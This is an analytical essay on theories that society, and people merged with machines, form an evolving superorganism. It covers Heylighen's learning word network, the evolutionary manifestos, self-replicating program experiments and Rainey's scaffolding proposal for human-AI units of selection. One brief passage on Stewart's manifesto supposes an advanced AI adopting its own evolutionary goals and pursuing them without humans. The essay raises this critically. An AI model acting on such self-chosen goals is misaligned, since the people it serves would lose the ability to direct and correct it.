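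Heylighen predicted that the network would learn, and with his doctoral student Johan Bollen he also designed a method for this and tested it on volunteers. At the time, people who wrote web pages created the links between them by hand and easily missed relevant pages. In *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, Bollen and Heylighen (1996) tried to make the links adjust automatically to the paths that people followed. They were inspired by Hebb's rule in neuroscience, according to which neurons active in close succession become more strongly connected.

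Every link in their network had a strength, and three rules changed it:

1. Frequency: when a user moves from A to B, the link from A to B gains 1.
2. Transitivity: if the user then moves from B to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Learning Webs* gives the reason, which is that C is probably relevant to A as well and a shortcut would save later users a step.
3. Symmetry: when a user moves from A to B, the reverse link from B to A gains 0.3, because a connection that is useful in one direction may be useful in the other.

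Suppose, for example, that someone moves from "house" to "family" and then to "father". The strengths change as follows.

| Link | Gain | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| house → family | 1 | Frequency |
| family → father | 1 | Frequency |
| house → father | 0.5 | Transitivity |
| family → house | 0.3 | Symmetry |
| father → family | 0.3 | Symmetry |

Transitivity and symmetry introduce new links, and frequency strengthens those that people go on to use. Bollen and Heylighen compared this to variation and selection. The rules can also combine to connect words that no user has linked. If many people go from "bed" to "house", symmetry strengthens the link from "house" back to "bed". A later user may then go from "family" to "house" and on to "bed", which strengthens a direct link from "family" to "bed".

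The network contained the 150 most frequent nouns in a large collection of English texts. All links began with small random strengths. A participant saw one noun and the ten words most strongly linked to it, listed in order, and chose the word most closely associated with it. The participant could also ask for ten more words. The chosen word then appeared with its own list, and the process repeated until the participant stopped, after about ten moves on average. Bollen and Heylighen ran the experiment twice, three months apart, each time with more than 600 volunteers recruited over the internet. They used symmetry only in the second run.

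The network became organised quickly. At the start, the ten words listed under "mind" were table, order, figure, party, question, school, act, history, fact and wife. After users had made 4,200 choices across the whole network, the list was thought, idea, knowledge, view, education, theory, development, research, change and problem. In each run, most nouns had joined large groups of related words after only 2,500 choices, although the network had 22,500 possible links. In the second run, Bollen and Heylighen found nine clusters and gave them names such as "time" (including day, week and century) and "office" (building, office, work and room).

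In the first run, nearly every path led into one cluster of popular, strongly connected words, so participants rarely visited the other words, whose links developed little. Symmetry reduced the problem by creating links that led back out. Participants also preferred words near the top of a list, which could have preserved chance differences in the random starting strengths of the links. Yet the clusters from the two runs overlapped by 76%, even though the runs had different starting strengths and different participants. Bollen and Heylighen did not consider two runs conclusive. The final stability is also less impressive than it looks, because adding a point barely changes a link that already has many.

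The finished network could answer simple queries through spreading activation. A user picked two words, activation passed from them along each link in proportion to the link's strength, and the word that received the most activation was the answer. For example, "society" and "control" led to "government". Heylighen reported that, within its 150 words, the network seemed to do about as well as a person at a television game in which players guess a word from clues.

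The experiment is good evidence for the narrow claim that a network can absorb its users' shared associations without an editor choosing the links. But people made all the judgements about meaning, and the researchers had given everyone the same task. In a whole society, people want different things and may disagree about what a good answer is.

### Cells that can change jobs

Heylighen treats people as the cells of the superorganism, but in his 1997 paper he calls them much more independent than cells or even ants. He compares society to sponges and slime moulds, whose cells can live alone as well as together. The slime mould comparison fits the finding by West and colleagues that neither slime moulds nor human societies have completed a transition. In 2007 Heylighen adds that a cell usually specialises early and permanently, whereas a person can change occupation.

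He also expects the independence to shrink. People already depend on society for food, water, shelter and health care, and he thinks their minds will become as closely connected to it as their bodies are. Wearable computers would come first, then direct links between brain and network. Someone might only have to think about going home, and a taxi would arrive, already paid for by a software agent.

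Early critics saw such ideas as a threat to freedom. In 1989 Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn announced Principia Cybernetica, a project to build a philosophy on cybernetics. Their proposals included a Cybernetic Manifesto, and Heylighen joined the project the following year. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Criticisms of Principia Cybernetica*, Joseph Goguen took words such as "control", "hierarchy" and "integration" as signs of a dangerous totalitarian ideology. Joslyn and Turchin replied that the words had an abstract, technical meaning and that human freedom was essential to their philosophy.

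Heylighen's more substantial reply is that totalitarian control works badly. A controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in what it controls, according to a law formulated by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A central office cannot match the variety of a whole society, so it has to leave most decisions to others. Heylighen cites the Soviet economy, where planners issued commands with little feedback about their effects and could not work out how many shoes people needed. Uniformity would also be inefficient, since even ant colonies find food better if some ants leave the established trails.

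He expects the constraints of integration to fall mainly on dictators and on organisations that abuse their power. Ordinary people would face rules more like traffic laws, which restrict drivers slightly but let them travel much further. Hermits and communes could stay outside as long as they did no harm, though he thinks few people would give up the benefits of belonging.

This is a good answer to the fear of a superorganism with a central command, but a weaker one to fears of losing control in other ways. Ashby's law favours autonomy over how to do a task, but the hospital still decides which rooms the cleaning firm must clean, and the firm may leave its own cleaners very little choice. Heylighen would reply that the tasks ultimately come from consumer demand, but people with more money have more influence on demand. His point about friction also applies to surveillance, because cheap sensors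 and networks make it easier to watch people whether or not an efficient society needs to. The argument also gives reason to expect human freedom only as long as independent human decisions are useful to the whole.

### A population of one

A separate problem is that if the superorganism is worldwide, natural selection cannot act at its level, however well its parts work together. Lewontin's conditions apply to populations, and there is only one such superorganism, which has no rivals and has left no offspring.

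Heylighen offers several ways around this problem. He argues that societies can reproduce in principle, and he treats Britain's former colonies as offshoots that inherited its language and customs, much as a plant's runner can become a new plant. Even if separate societies do reproduce this way, the example does not help a worldwide society. Heylighen writes that distance no longer makes a society independent, and he suggests that the offspring of a global society would be colonies on other planets.

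He also considers a world split into blocs, which could become competing superorganisms. He thinks the split would be unlikely to last, because the less successful bloc would come under pressure to open up and copy the other, as he believes happened in the Cold War. Such copying spreads successful practices without either bloc reproducing, and it would eventually remove the differences that selection between blocs depends on.

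His main answer is that the whole can improve without selection between wholes. Within a society, suppliers compete to meet one another's needs, and those that do it badly change or disappear. As the parts adapt to one another, the network becomes more efficient "without need for external selection".

The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson challenged this view in a conversation with Heylighen, *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (Heylighen and Wilson, 2021). Wilson distinguishes a system whose members each pursue a successful strategy from one that is adapted as a whole. In some primate groups, for example, bullies do well while everyone else suffers, and an ecosystem may be stable without working well for its members. Wilson accepts that parts can serve a whole without intending to, as if led by an invisible hand, but only after selection has acted on the whole. He finds this kind of organisation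 in the best-run nations, companies and religions, but mostly not yet at the global scale.

Heylighen thinks Wilson is too pessimistic. He says that science already works across borders and that people overlook successful coordination because the news reports failures. He argues that nobody can work out what is best for something as complicated as the world, so each part has to adjust to its neighbours. Those neighbours then adjust to theirs, and the adaptation spreads. He admits that the process does not always work, and gives global warming as an example.

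Heylighen then proposes a compromise based on a theory of self-maintaining networks of reactions. When a disturbance makes such a network unstable, it can change into a slightly different one that keeps most of the same ingredients, and if that one fails, it changes again. He describes this as evolution in which "nothing gets killed". When Belgians elect a new government, he says, one regime replaces another but nobody thinks that Belgium has died. Wilson objects that the old arrangement has died, and that much innovation in business comes from new companies replacing those that fail. By the end, Heylighen agrees that governments should experiment with policies from above, and both men treat the balance between local and global selection as unsettled.

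Heylighen is right that a single system can become better adapted. A child learns to ride a bicycle by trying movements and keeping those that work, and reproduction plays no part in it. The word network improved in a similar way. But learning within one system doesn't make that system an evolutionary individual.

Trial and error also needs a standard of success. The child's standard comes from a sense of balance and a capacity for pain, which natural selection shaped over many generations. Bollen and Heylighen set the rules for the word network and could see that symmetry helped when the second run went better than the first. They were judging whole networks, which is close to what Wilson says a system needs. Global society has no comparable judge. Markets respond to what buyers will pay for, and Heylighen accepts that they neglect costs such as pollution unless a government steps in. Global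 society also might not survive one serious mistake, because it is a single system, whereas a population can lose many badly adapted members and continue.

Having only one global superorganism also creates a difficulty for Heylighen's account of cooperation. He argues that cooperative rules spread through competition between groups that follow different rules, and he expects global communication to make those rules converge. As they converge, such competition becomes less able to favour good rules over bad ones. Pressure to conform would continue, but it enforces whatever the majority believes. Stewart's warlord would likewise have no rivals to restrain him.

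### Integrated, but not an evolutionary individual

Heylighen makes a reasonable case that global society is a partly integrated system. Its members specialise, depend on distant strangers, and share a network that stores and processes what they know. His evidence consists mostly of trends and analogies, so it gives little idea of how far the process has gone. In his historical review, he also acknowledges the view among evolutionary biologists that humanity "cannot as yet be viewed as a superorganism", because free riders and conflict remain serious obstacles.

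He has not shown that global society is an evolutionary individual, and his modest claim does not require it to be one. If the worldwide network broke up, many people might die, but the survivors could still have children in smaller groups, as people did for most of history, whereas a mitochondrion cannot reproduce outside its cell. Computers and roads multiply only when people make more of them, and neither people nor machines pass on their traits through the reproduction of global society as a whole.

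Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain*, a short statement by Heylighen, leaves open whether the transition will join all of humanity into a single "super-being" or enhance individuals and so produce a multitude of "meta-beings". Unlike a single super-being, meta-beings could form a population whose members differ. For natural selection to act on them as units, they would also have to produce offspring that inherited the combination of person and machine.

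## How do the evolutionary manifestos expect humans and computers to merge?

Heylighen mostly describes where he thinks society is heading, but some of his associates have urged people to help it get there. Turchin and Joslyn did so in October 1989 in Principia Cybernetica's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, a list of 21 short points. John Stewart, a member of a research group at Heylighen's university, published his own manifesto in 2008. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, has not issued a manifesto, but his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) presents AI as the latest in a long series of evolutionary mergers.

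### Super-beings and human plankton

Turchin and Joslyn regard the metasystem transition as the basic step of evolution, and human society as the most recent one. They think that natural selection has given way to conscious effort, because people produce and select new ideas in their heads. They expect existing cultures to grow into a world society with a single government, and individuals to join physically into "human super-beings" by connecting their nervous systems.

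For Turchin and Joslyn, the attraction of joining is immortality. They think a person is a way of organising matter, and this organisation could survive even if something else replaced the matter. Their text hardly mentions computers, except as an example of how much information people can already store. *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*, which Heylighen wrote for Principia Cybernetica in 1993, gives machines a larger role. It describes hybrid organisms made of living tissue, electronic networks or other media, in which the border between brain and computer no longer matters.

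Turchin and Joslyn insist that joining the merger must be voluntary, and they expect only a small part of humanity to join because the desire for immortality varies widely. They also base this expectation on the history of life, in which complex organisms appeared without replacing simple ones. People who declined would live on as "human plankton", unable to compete with the super-beings, who would settle space and ultimately control the universe.

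Turchin and Joslyn also see a conflict between integration and freedom for those who do join. In their view, humanity would reach a dead end if it refused to integrate or if integration suppressed individual creativity. To resolve the conflict, they compare people to the body's cells, which continue to metabolise and divide within an organism. They argue that members of a super-being would likewise continue to exercise free will.

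The comparison with cell division is less reassuring than they suppose. An animal's cells keep dividing, but the body regulates when they do, and nearly all their lineages end when the animal dies. A cell line that multiplies without this regulation is a tumour. If free will survived in a super-being the way cell division survives in a body, members would have it only where it served the whole.

Super-beings avoid one problem with Heylighen's worldwide superorganism, because there could be many of them and they could compete. But they would not need to reproduce. Turchin and Joslyn argue that natural selection has to destroy old organisms to make room for new ones, and that this is no longer necessary for evolution now that new ideas arise in the brain. A being that never dies and leaves no offspring is not an evolutionary individual, even if its members are closely joined.

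The manifesto makes few testable claims. It calls its own ideas about integration "very abstract and vague" and gives no dates. Its prediction would be wrong if people with connected nervous systems were no better at acting together than people who talk to each other. One of its general claims, that whatever does not develop perishes, already looks false, because plankton, its own example, have lived alongside more complex organisms for hundreds of millions of years.

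Cadell Last, who worked with Heylighen in Brussels, applied Turchin's concept of metasystem transitions to human history in 2015. He counted three so far, each based on a new medium and a new source of energy: language and hunting, writing and farming, and printing and fossil fuels. He expected a fourth, based on the internet and renewable energy, to organise humanity at the global level. Three pairings picked out in hindsight are weak evidence for a fourth. A new medium also does not always create a new unit of selection; printing, for example, did not.

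### How a manager makes cooperation pay

Stewart (2008), in *The Evolutionary Manifesto*, pays more attention to how a merger could happen. He argues that cooperative groups tend to outcompete isolated individuals at every level of life, because a larger group commands more resources and can survive a wider range of threats. Molecules formed cells, cells formed animals, and human families formed bands, tribes and eventually nations. However, within any group, members who take the benefits of cooperation without contributing generally do better than those who contribute.

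Trade partly solves the free-rider problem, since people can refuse to deal with anyone who gives nothing back. But it does not work for benefits that everyone receives whether or not they contribute. Stewart thinks evolution has solved this by constraining members in ways that punish free riding and reward contributions. In a passage that Integral World quotes, he gives governance and management as examples. The constraints have to be more powerful than the members, who could otherwise escape them. Whoever controls a group through such constraints is its manager.

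Suppose a group has ten members. Each can give up 4 units to produce 10, which the group shares equally, so a contributor gets back only 1 unit of what they produce. Now suppose a manager keeps a share of everything the group produces, uses 5 units to watch the members, and imposes a penalty of 5 on anyone who does not contribute.

| | All ten contribute | One member stops contributing |
|---|---|---|
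| No manager | Each member gains 6 | The free rider gains 9, the others 5 |
| Manager keeps 20% | Each member gains 4, the manager 15 | The free rider gains 2.2, the others 3.2, the manager 13 |
| Manager keeps 80% | Each member loses 2, the manager gains 75 | The free rider loses 3.2, the others 2.2, the manager gains 67 |

Without a manager, each member does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, so everyone ends up with nothing. A manager who keeps 20% and punishes free riders makes contributing the better choice, and each member ends up with 4. The manager doesn't need goodwill to do this, because without the punishment, production and the manager's income would both fall to zero. Stewart's warlord protects cooperation in the community he exploits for the same reason.

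The last row shows the mechanism's limits. A manager who keeps 80% earns five times as much, and the members still contribute because they would lose even more by stopping. But they are worse off than if the group had never formed. A manager who profits from a group has a reason to make it productive, but no reason to leave its members more than they need to keep working. The members are protected if they can leave for a manager who takes less or remove the one they have.

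Stewart recognises the danger, writing that much of evolution has been about what humans call exploitation and class struggle, and that a group succeeds only when something constrains the powerful as well. For human society he proposes a kind of market in governance, in which those who govern have to exchange their services with the people affected. He regards present-day democracy as a small first step towards this.

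He says evolution has used such constraints to organise cooperation at every level, but this is too general. The cells of a body cooperate largely because they are clones, and honeybee workers police one another without a manager. Mitochondria depend on the cell's reproduction for their own, so harming the cell harms them too. A manager is one of several solutions, though it may be the most relevant for people, who are mostly unrelated and can reproduce outside any particular group.

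### From a managed group to a managed planet

Stewart expects the next step to be a global society whose government aligns the interests of every citizen, company and nation with those of the whole. Corporations interested only in profit would then look for ways to benefit society, because nothing else would make money. *Strategies for Advancing Evolution* describes this step as a society that rewards only actions that advance its interests and those of its members.

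Stewart's main example is global warming. Each country benefits when others cut emissions but pays for its own cuts, so the large emitters have an incentive to let others act. He concludes that these conflicts make voluntary agreement almost impossible, and cites the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, as proof. A world government could impose the cuts on countries, as the United States government does on its states.

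The argument also makes it hard to see how a world government could begin. Countries that cannot agree to limit their emissions would have to agree to a government that could overrule them on emissions and everything else. Stewart relies on major crises to increase support for a world government, and on a growing movement of people committed to advancing evolution, whom he calls intentional evolutionaries. He does not propose creating a manager by conquest, as warlords could.

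Stewart also accepts that natural selection would not act on a planet-wide entity, because it would have no immediate competitors. At first the entity would be "more vegetable than animal", able to keep its internal affairs in order but not to act as a whole. He argues that its members would have to foresee what future evolution will require and design the society accordingly.

This reply is more candid than Heylighen's, but it changes the claim. The earlier mergers in Stewart's series happened without anyone intending them. If the next one will happen only when enough people decide on it, the series gives little reason to expect it. It shows at most that large cooperative groups are possible and often successful.

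Stewart's trend is hard to disprove because he allows it to meander, go backwards, and stall until evolution finds an efficient enough way forward, so almost any history would fit. Biologists could check his claim that a growing share of living things belongs to larger and larger cooperative groups. Even if this is true, it does not mean that lineages in general tend to merge, since, as Okasha points out, the great majority of bacterial and archaeal lineages never have. The manager mechanism is easier to test, because it would be wrong if groups with effective managers were no more cooperative or successful than groups without them.

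### What Stewart expects of machines

Machines have a small part in Stewart's manifesto, and he does not describe a person and a computer becoming one being. He mentions artificial intelligence on four occasions:

1. The global society will manage a larger symbiotic organisation that includes the planet's living things, machines and AI.
2. Global government must constrain AI, and technologies for altering humans, so that they serve society's interests.
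3. AI that is sufficiently developed will choose to pursue evolutionary goals for itself.
4. AI and computer simulations will help people to understand complex systems.

In the first two cases, people and their institutions are the managers, and AI is one of the things they manage. Humans and AI merge only in the sense that they belong to one managed system, as a farmer, cattle and a tractor belong to one farm. Stewart expects humans to improve mainly through meditation and similar practices that would free them from inherited desires. His later book, *Human Superintelligence*, is also about people improving their own minds.

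The claim that AI will choose evolutionary goals is the boldest of the four, and Stewart has the least support for it. He thinks any sufficiently developed being will prefer life to oblivion and see that life can last only if it keeps evolving. But he concedes that some humans may never come to value this. He also traces people's wider values to a childhood that an AI hasn't had, in which attachment to the mother extends to family, school and nation.

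Evolutionary goals would not necessarily protect people either. Stewart wants life to keep evolving, and he welcomes a future in which it repeatedly gives up its present form for what it can become. An AI that considered itself a form of life could pursue that goal without humans.

### Agüera y Arcas and evolution by merger

Agüera y Arcas gives machines a much larger role. He starts from symbiogenesis, the biologist Lynn Margulis's theory that organisms become more complex by merging, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with their host. According to Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he considers Darwin's mutation and selection half of evolution and symbiogenesis the other half. A talk announcement from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center presents the major transitions, the growth of brains and the development of AI as stages of a single process, "computational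 symbiogenesis".

Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a book chapter, classifies the emergence of AI as a major transition in Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's sense. It also suggests that artificial general intelligence could be said to have begun in the 1940s, when the first simple machines learned to predict sequences. Those machines could not reproduce, and the people who built them did not depend on them. If cooperation this loose counts as a merger, people have probably merged with nearly every technology they use widely.

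His strongest support comes from an experiment in which Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024, *Computational Life*) tested whether programs that copy themselves would arise from random ones if nobody rewarded copying. They filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programming language was a version of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language, in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The rest do nothing when executed.

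In each round, or epoch, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair into a string of 128 bytes, ran it, and cut it in half. The instructions could copy or change any byte in the string, so a program could overwrite itself or its partner. At first most pairings did very little. But a program that happened to copy itself over its partner returned to the soup as two copies, each able to do the same.

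Successful copying fills the soup with repeated code, which compresses much more than random bytes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used this to detect when replicators had taken over. In about 40% of 1,000 runs with a low rate of random mutation, replicators took over within 16,000 epochs. They then varied the conditions to find out why replicators took over.

| Conditions | Share of runs with a takeover |
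|---|---|
| Standard, 16,000 epochs | About 40% |
| No mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings, 16,000 epochs | About 50% |
| Standard, only 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| One handwritten replicator added, 128 epochs | 22% |

Replicators still arose when mutation was turned off, so random changes from outside were not essential. Most replicators were also not present from the start. A replicator in the original soup would often have taken over within 128 epochs, as the handwritten one did in about a fifth of runs, but a takeover happened that early in only 3 of 1,000 runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

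The result did not hold in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. A handwritten replicator spread readily there, but none arose from random programs even after billions of executions. The shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language, and they suspect that programs of this length were too unlikely to arise by chance.

### Did the programs evolve by merging?

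The abstract of a lecture, Complexity Digest's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025), concludes from such experiments that artificial life evolves through small replicators merging into bigger ones, rather than through random mutation and selection, as biologists usually assume. Later work by Agüera y Arcas's own team makes this harder to accept.

The 2024 experiment could detect a replicator only after it had taken over. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), including Agüera y Arcas, developed a direct test. They placed a program next to random partners, let it copy itself five times in a row, and checked how much of it had survived. This test let them compare the soup with other ways of finding a first replicator.

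The soup needed about 5 million programs on average. Generating completely random programs took about 29 million, so interaction between programs did help. But when the researchers raised the share of instructions to about half of all bytes, random generation needed only 450,000. Adding one more useful value to the favoured bytes reduced this to 94,000, about a fiftieth of what the soup needed. (Knierim and colleagues give the gain as roughly 25 times, which fits a count of interactions, each of which produces two programs to test.)

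The comparison makes random search look slightly better than it is, because people who knew how the language works chose a mix of bytes that helped it. When Knierim and colleagues mutated 1% of the bytes at a time without favouring any values, they had to test about 440 million programs, far more than the soup did. Interaction therefore helps somewhat when nobody knows in advance which bytes are useful, but it was not as uniquely powerful as the idea of evolution by merger would suggest.

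The team also tested merging directly. They defined a merger as the copying of a run of two or more bytes that had not been copied together before, and cancelled any interaction in which mergers built on one another beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared, though somewhat more slowly under the strictest limits that allowed any copying. But the limits did prevent replicators from taking over the soup. Knierim and colleagues conclude that building programs up from earlier pieces is not necessary for discovering a replicator. They still think biology makes powerful use of recombination, but no longer regard this system as a good model of it.

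A more basic difference is that the two partners that formed the complex cell could already reproduce separately, while the soup starts with programs that do not reproduce. This makes it closer to a model of how life began than of how living things merge. The soup came closest to a transition when it used Forth, another programming language, in which a single byte can copy itself. Programs that copied their whole string soon appeared and built on this one-byte replicator.

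Simulations based on the Z80, a real microprocessor, produced groups of coexisting replicators that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare to symbiotic ecosystems. Replicators with a better method of copying usually displaced them in the end. The team did not show that the members of a group reproduced together, so their coexistence does not amount to a merger.

*Computational Life* also started with a working computer. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares this Google experiment with earlier simulations by Nils Barricelli, in which self-copying structures also emerged from simple interacting elements. Barricelli's "norms" defined how the elements interacted, whereas a fixed interpreter runs every program in the Google experiment. Its replicators never had to build or power the machine that copied them, and AI models today don't either. The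 experiment therefore cannot show whether software and the people who maintain it would come to reproduce as a single unit.

In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect that AI, if it follows the pattern of earlier transitions, will be plural, social and closely entangled with humans. They reject the idea of a single machine that improves itself to godlike intelligence. One system that outperformed all others and ran without people would be strong evidence against their prediction.

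### From a trend to a duty

Even if evolution favours larger and larger mergers, it does not follow that people should help bring one about. Parasites have evolved many times, but nobody concludes that we should create more of them. Inferring what should happen from what does happen is a mistake that philosophers often call the naturalistic fallacy.

Turchin and Joslyn write that people choose their highest goals freely, but also that their ethics demands that everyone maximise the potential for further integration and evolution. They connect the two with a warning that humanity will not survive otherwise and a claim that all ethical and religious traditions share a will to immortality. Yet they expect that most people will not want immortality enough to join a super-being, and on this argument those people have no reason to work towards one.

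Stewart addresses the fallacy directly. He agrees that facts alone cannot tell people what to do, so he begins with a value:

1. It is better for life to continue than to end.
2. Life on Earth will not last unless people deliberately advance evolution.
3. People who accept the first point should therefore advance evolution.

This avoids the fallacy, since the conclusion now rests on a value as well as a fact. The second step is the weak point, because bacteria have lasted for more than three billion years without planning anything. Stewart replies that they would probably not survive the death of the Sun, but that is billions of years away and does not explain his urgency. His urgency comes from nuclear war, global warming and the exhaustion of fossil fuels, which he thinks a collapsed civilisation would need to rebuild. These are equally good reasons to prevent wars and cut emissions whether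 or not evolution has a direction. An evolutionary direction would not justify a harmful world government either.

Stewart's treatment of people who disagree is also a problem. He thinks sufficiently developed beings will share his basic value, and he compares those who never adopt the evolutionary outlook to children who cannot leave home for school. On this account, anyone who objects has not yet matured, so disagreement can never be evidence against his view.

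Stewart promises a global government that aligns everyone's interests with those of the whole, but he also writes that spending resources on evolutionary goals would go against the interests of citizens who do not share them. He proposes to wait until a majority shares these goals, after which society would use whatever resources the project needed. The minority would still be citizens, and so better off than human plankton, but their society's resources would go toward a future they had not chosen.

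Agüera y Arcas draws a somewhat reassuring conclusion from the trend and doesn't ask for such a commitment in these writings. In an essay summarised in Noema's *The Prospect of ‘More Than Human’ Intelligence*, he and James Manyika, a colleague at Google, argue that increasingly autonomous models are more likely to behave in a "friendly" way that reflects their interdependence than to go rogue. But the interdependence in that summary is between one model and the others that helped to form it, so it would protect people only if the models also depended on people.

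## How could a person and an AI system become one unit of selection?

Natural selection could act on a person and an AI system together only if the pair had offspring that inherited the combination. The evolutionary manifestos contain little about how this could start. Paul Rainey, who studies the evolution of bacterial groups at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, has proposed a way it could happen even if nobody wants a merger.

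### Selection cannot create its own conditions

The first groups of cells had no way of reproducing as groups, and selection among groups cannot explain how they started to. Selection can act on groups only if they already vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. Rainey (2023), in an essay for the magazine *Max Planck Research*, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem.

Sometimes the members of a group already have an ability that the group can use. Snowflake yeast, for example, grows in branching clusters of cells. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey notes that genes controlling cell death in single yeast cells also help branches break off a cluster, and each broken branch is a new cluster. Selection among clusters isn't needed to explain how these genes originated. But in many groups, the members have no obvious ability of this kind.

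Rainey looks for the answer in the evolving organism's surroundings, whereas biologists have usually looked inside the organism. In his account, which he calls ecological scaffolding, a scaffold is an outside condition, such as an environment or a law, that makes a group reproduce as a unit before it can do so by itself.

### Reeds in a pond

Rainey's main illustration is a pond full of single-celled organisms that need oxygen and use up most of what is in the water. Oxygen is plentiful at the surface, but cells can grow there only by holding on to reeds. One cell settles on each reed, and its descendants form a mat around the stem. The reeds stand too far apart for the mats to merge. Each mat eventually grows so heavy that it collapses and dies, and a cell from a surviving mat can then colonise the vacant reed.

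The pond now supplies Lewontin's conditions at the level of mats, although no cell has evolved to live in a group.

| Condition | What supplies it |
|---|---|
| Variation | Separate reeds keep mats of different types apart |
| Reproduction | A cell from one mat founds a new mat on a vacant reed |
| Heredity | Each new mat grows from a single cell, so it resembles the mat that the cell came from |

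Selection then works on two timescales. Within a mat, cells that divide faster become more common. But if rapid growth makes a mat collapse early, its cells have less time to reach other reeds. Cells that divide more slowly because they make more of the glue that holds the mat together may do better in the long run, so what helps the mat begins to help the cell too.

Rainey expects mats in this situation to evolve a life cycle in which some cells build the mat and others disperse to start new ones. He cites laboratory experiments in which bacteria evolved such life cycles. Once the mats can produce their own offspring, they no longer depend on the reeds to reproduce.

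A scaffold does not always lead to integration. Australia's rabbits acted as a scaffold for the myxoma virus, but the virus populations had no division of labour.

### The red-green experiment

The cells in a mat are all of the same kind, so the pond is a model of a fraternal transition. When the partners are of different kinds, each new group also has to receive both in a suitable proportion. Rainey reports an experiment on this problem by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell, who used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The strains were genetically identical except that one made a red fluorescent protein and the other a green one. An equal mixture looks yellow.

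Rogers and McConnell put equal mixtures into 60 wells of a plastic plate, so that each well held a separate community. Every 48 hours they did the following:

1. They chose 30 communities to reproduce and discarded the other 30.
2. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community.
3. They put each sample into a well of fresh food on a new plate, which brought the number of communities back to 60.

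They continued for 35 cycles, or 70 days. In one version of the experiment they chose the 30 communities at random, and in the other they chose those whose colour was closest to yellow.

Green cells grow faster than red ones, so competition inside the wells favoured green whether communities were chosen to reproduce at random or by colour. When the choice was random, green cells took over every community. When it depended on colour, communities that became too green left no offspring, and yellow communities persisted to the end.

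Chance also made it harder to keep communities yellow. Even if a well contains equal numbers of red and green cells, a sample of 100 may easily contain 40 red cells or 60, and the new community starts from that ratio. By choosing the yellowest communities each time, the researchers removed the worst of these errors before they could build up.

The experiment shows that selection on communities can overcome selection on the cells inside them, even when the partners have no history of living together. But the communities were units only because the researchers kept them apart, moved the cells and decided which communities would reproduce. Rainey does not report that the bacteria evolved a way to keep the balance themselves.

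For that step he relies on a mathematical model published in 2020 by Guilhem Doulcier and colleagues, including Rainey. In the model, the growth of each cell type depends on how many cells of both types are present, and this dependence can evolve. Communities evolve the ability to correct an unbalanced starting mix of the two types as they grow. Offspring communities then keep resembling their parents even after the modellers remove the scaffold.

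### How heredity can improve

Rainey explains with an example why such a correction would spread. Suppose that only one in ten offspring communities closely resembles its parent. In one community a mutant red cell then arises that tends to interact with green cells, and as a result half of that community's offspring resemble it. Each community that reproduces in the experiment leaves two offspring, so the expected numbers of faithful offspring are:

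- without the mutant: 2 × 0.1 = 0.2
- with the mutant: 2 × 0.5 = 1

If only faithful offspring go on to reproduce, the ratio of communities with the mutant to those without it grows fivefold each cycle. If one community in 60 has the mutant at the start, the ratio would go from 1:59 to 5:59, then 25:59, then 125:59, so about two-thirds of communities would have the mutant after three cycles. These figures are only an illustration. The advantage in the real experiment would be smaller, because half the communities survive each cycle even if few of them are a good yellow.

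The example suggests a solution to the chicken-and-egg problem. Selection on groups can begin while offspring groups resemble their parents very poorly, as long as something outside the groups keeps the process going. Selection then favours any change that improves the resemblance. For example, red and green cells might stick together, or release substances that affect each other's growth. One might also engulf the other, as may have happened in the merger that produced complex cells, so that the two pass to the next generation together.

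### Why a human beehive is unlikely

Laws, customs and religious rules could act as scaffolds for humans. Rainey first considers whether they could turn societies into units that reproduce like honeybee colonies. A government might assign everyone to a group, forbid people to move between groups and allow them to have children only within their own. When a group reached a certain size or achieved some other goal, the government would split it in two, and the new groups would replace those that had failed.

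Selection would act on such groups as long as the government enforced the rules, but Rainey finds it hard to imagine how anyone could sustain the enforcement. He also sees almost no chance that the groups would eventually maintain the arrangement by themselves. Their members would still be tempted to defect, and a new group might not resemble its parent because of genetic mixing.

Rainey thinks only a human equivalent of the queen bee would make a difference. If one line in each group did all the breeding, the members would be close kin and new groups would resemble old ones. He calls this "an infinitely remote possibility", and a horrific one to people today.

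Existing societies compete, and one may expand at another's expense. Rainey compares this to grey squirrels replacing red squirrels in parts of Britain. One population grows and another shrinks, but neither reproduces as a unit. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* similarly accepts that human societies may have gone through major transitions, but denies that these were transitions in individuality. Other researchers disagree. Carmel and colleagues describe a model by Andersson and Czárán in which closed groups of early humans, each with its own culture, became higher-level units more than 500,000 years ago.

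### A device for every child

Rainey thinks a merger between a person and an AI system would be much easier to bring about, because people already vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, and only the AI would have to be made to do so. In his 2023 proposal, a law requires everyone to have an AI device. When people have a child, the contents of the parents' AI, including algorithms that have adapted to the parents through years of use, go onto a new device for that child.

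If each child received a copy of its parents' AI, pairs of a person and an AI would meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. The pairs would vary because devices that learn from different users become different. A pair would reproduce when a child is born and receives its copy. The child would resemble its parents because of their genes, and its AI would resemble theirs because it was copied. For selection to act, the pairing must also affect how many children people have. Rainey points out that phones already influence whom people meet, how they look after their health and where they travel.

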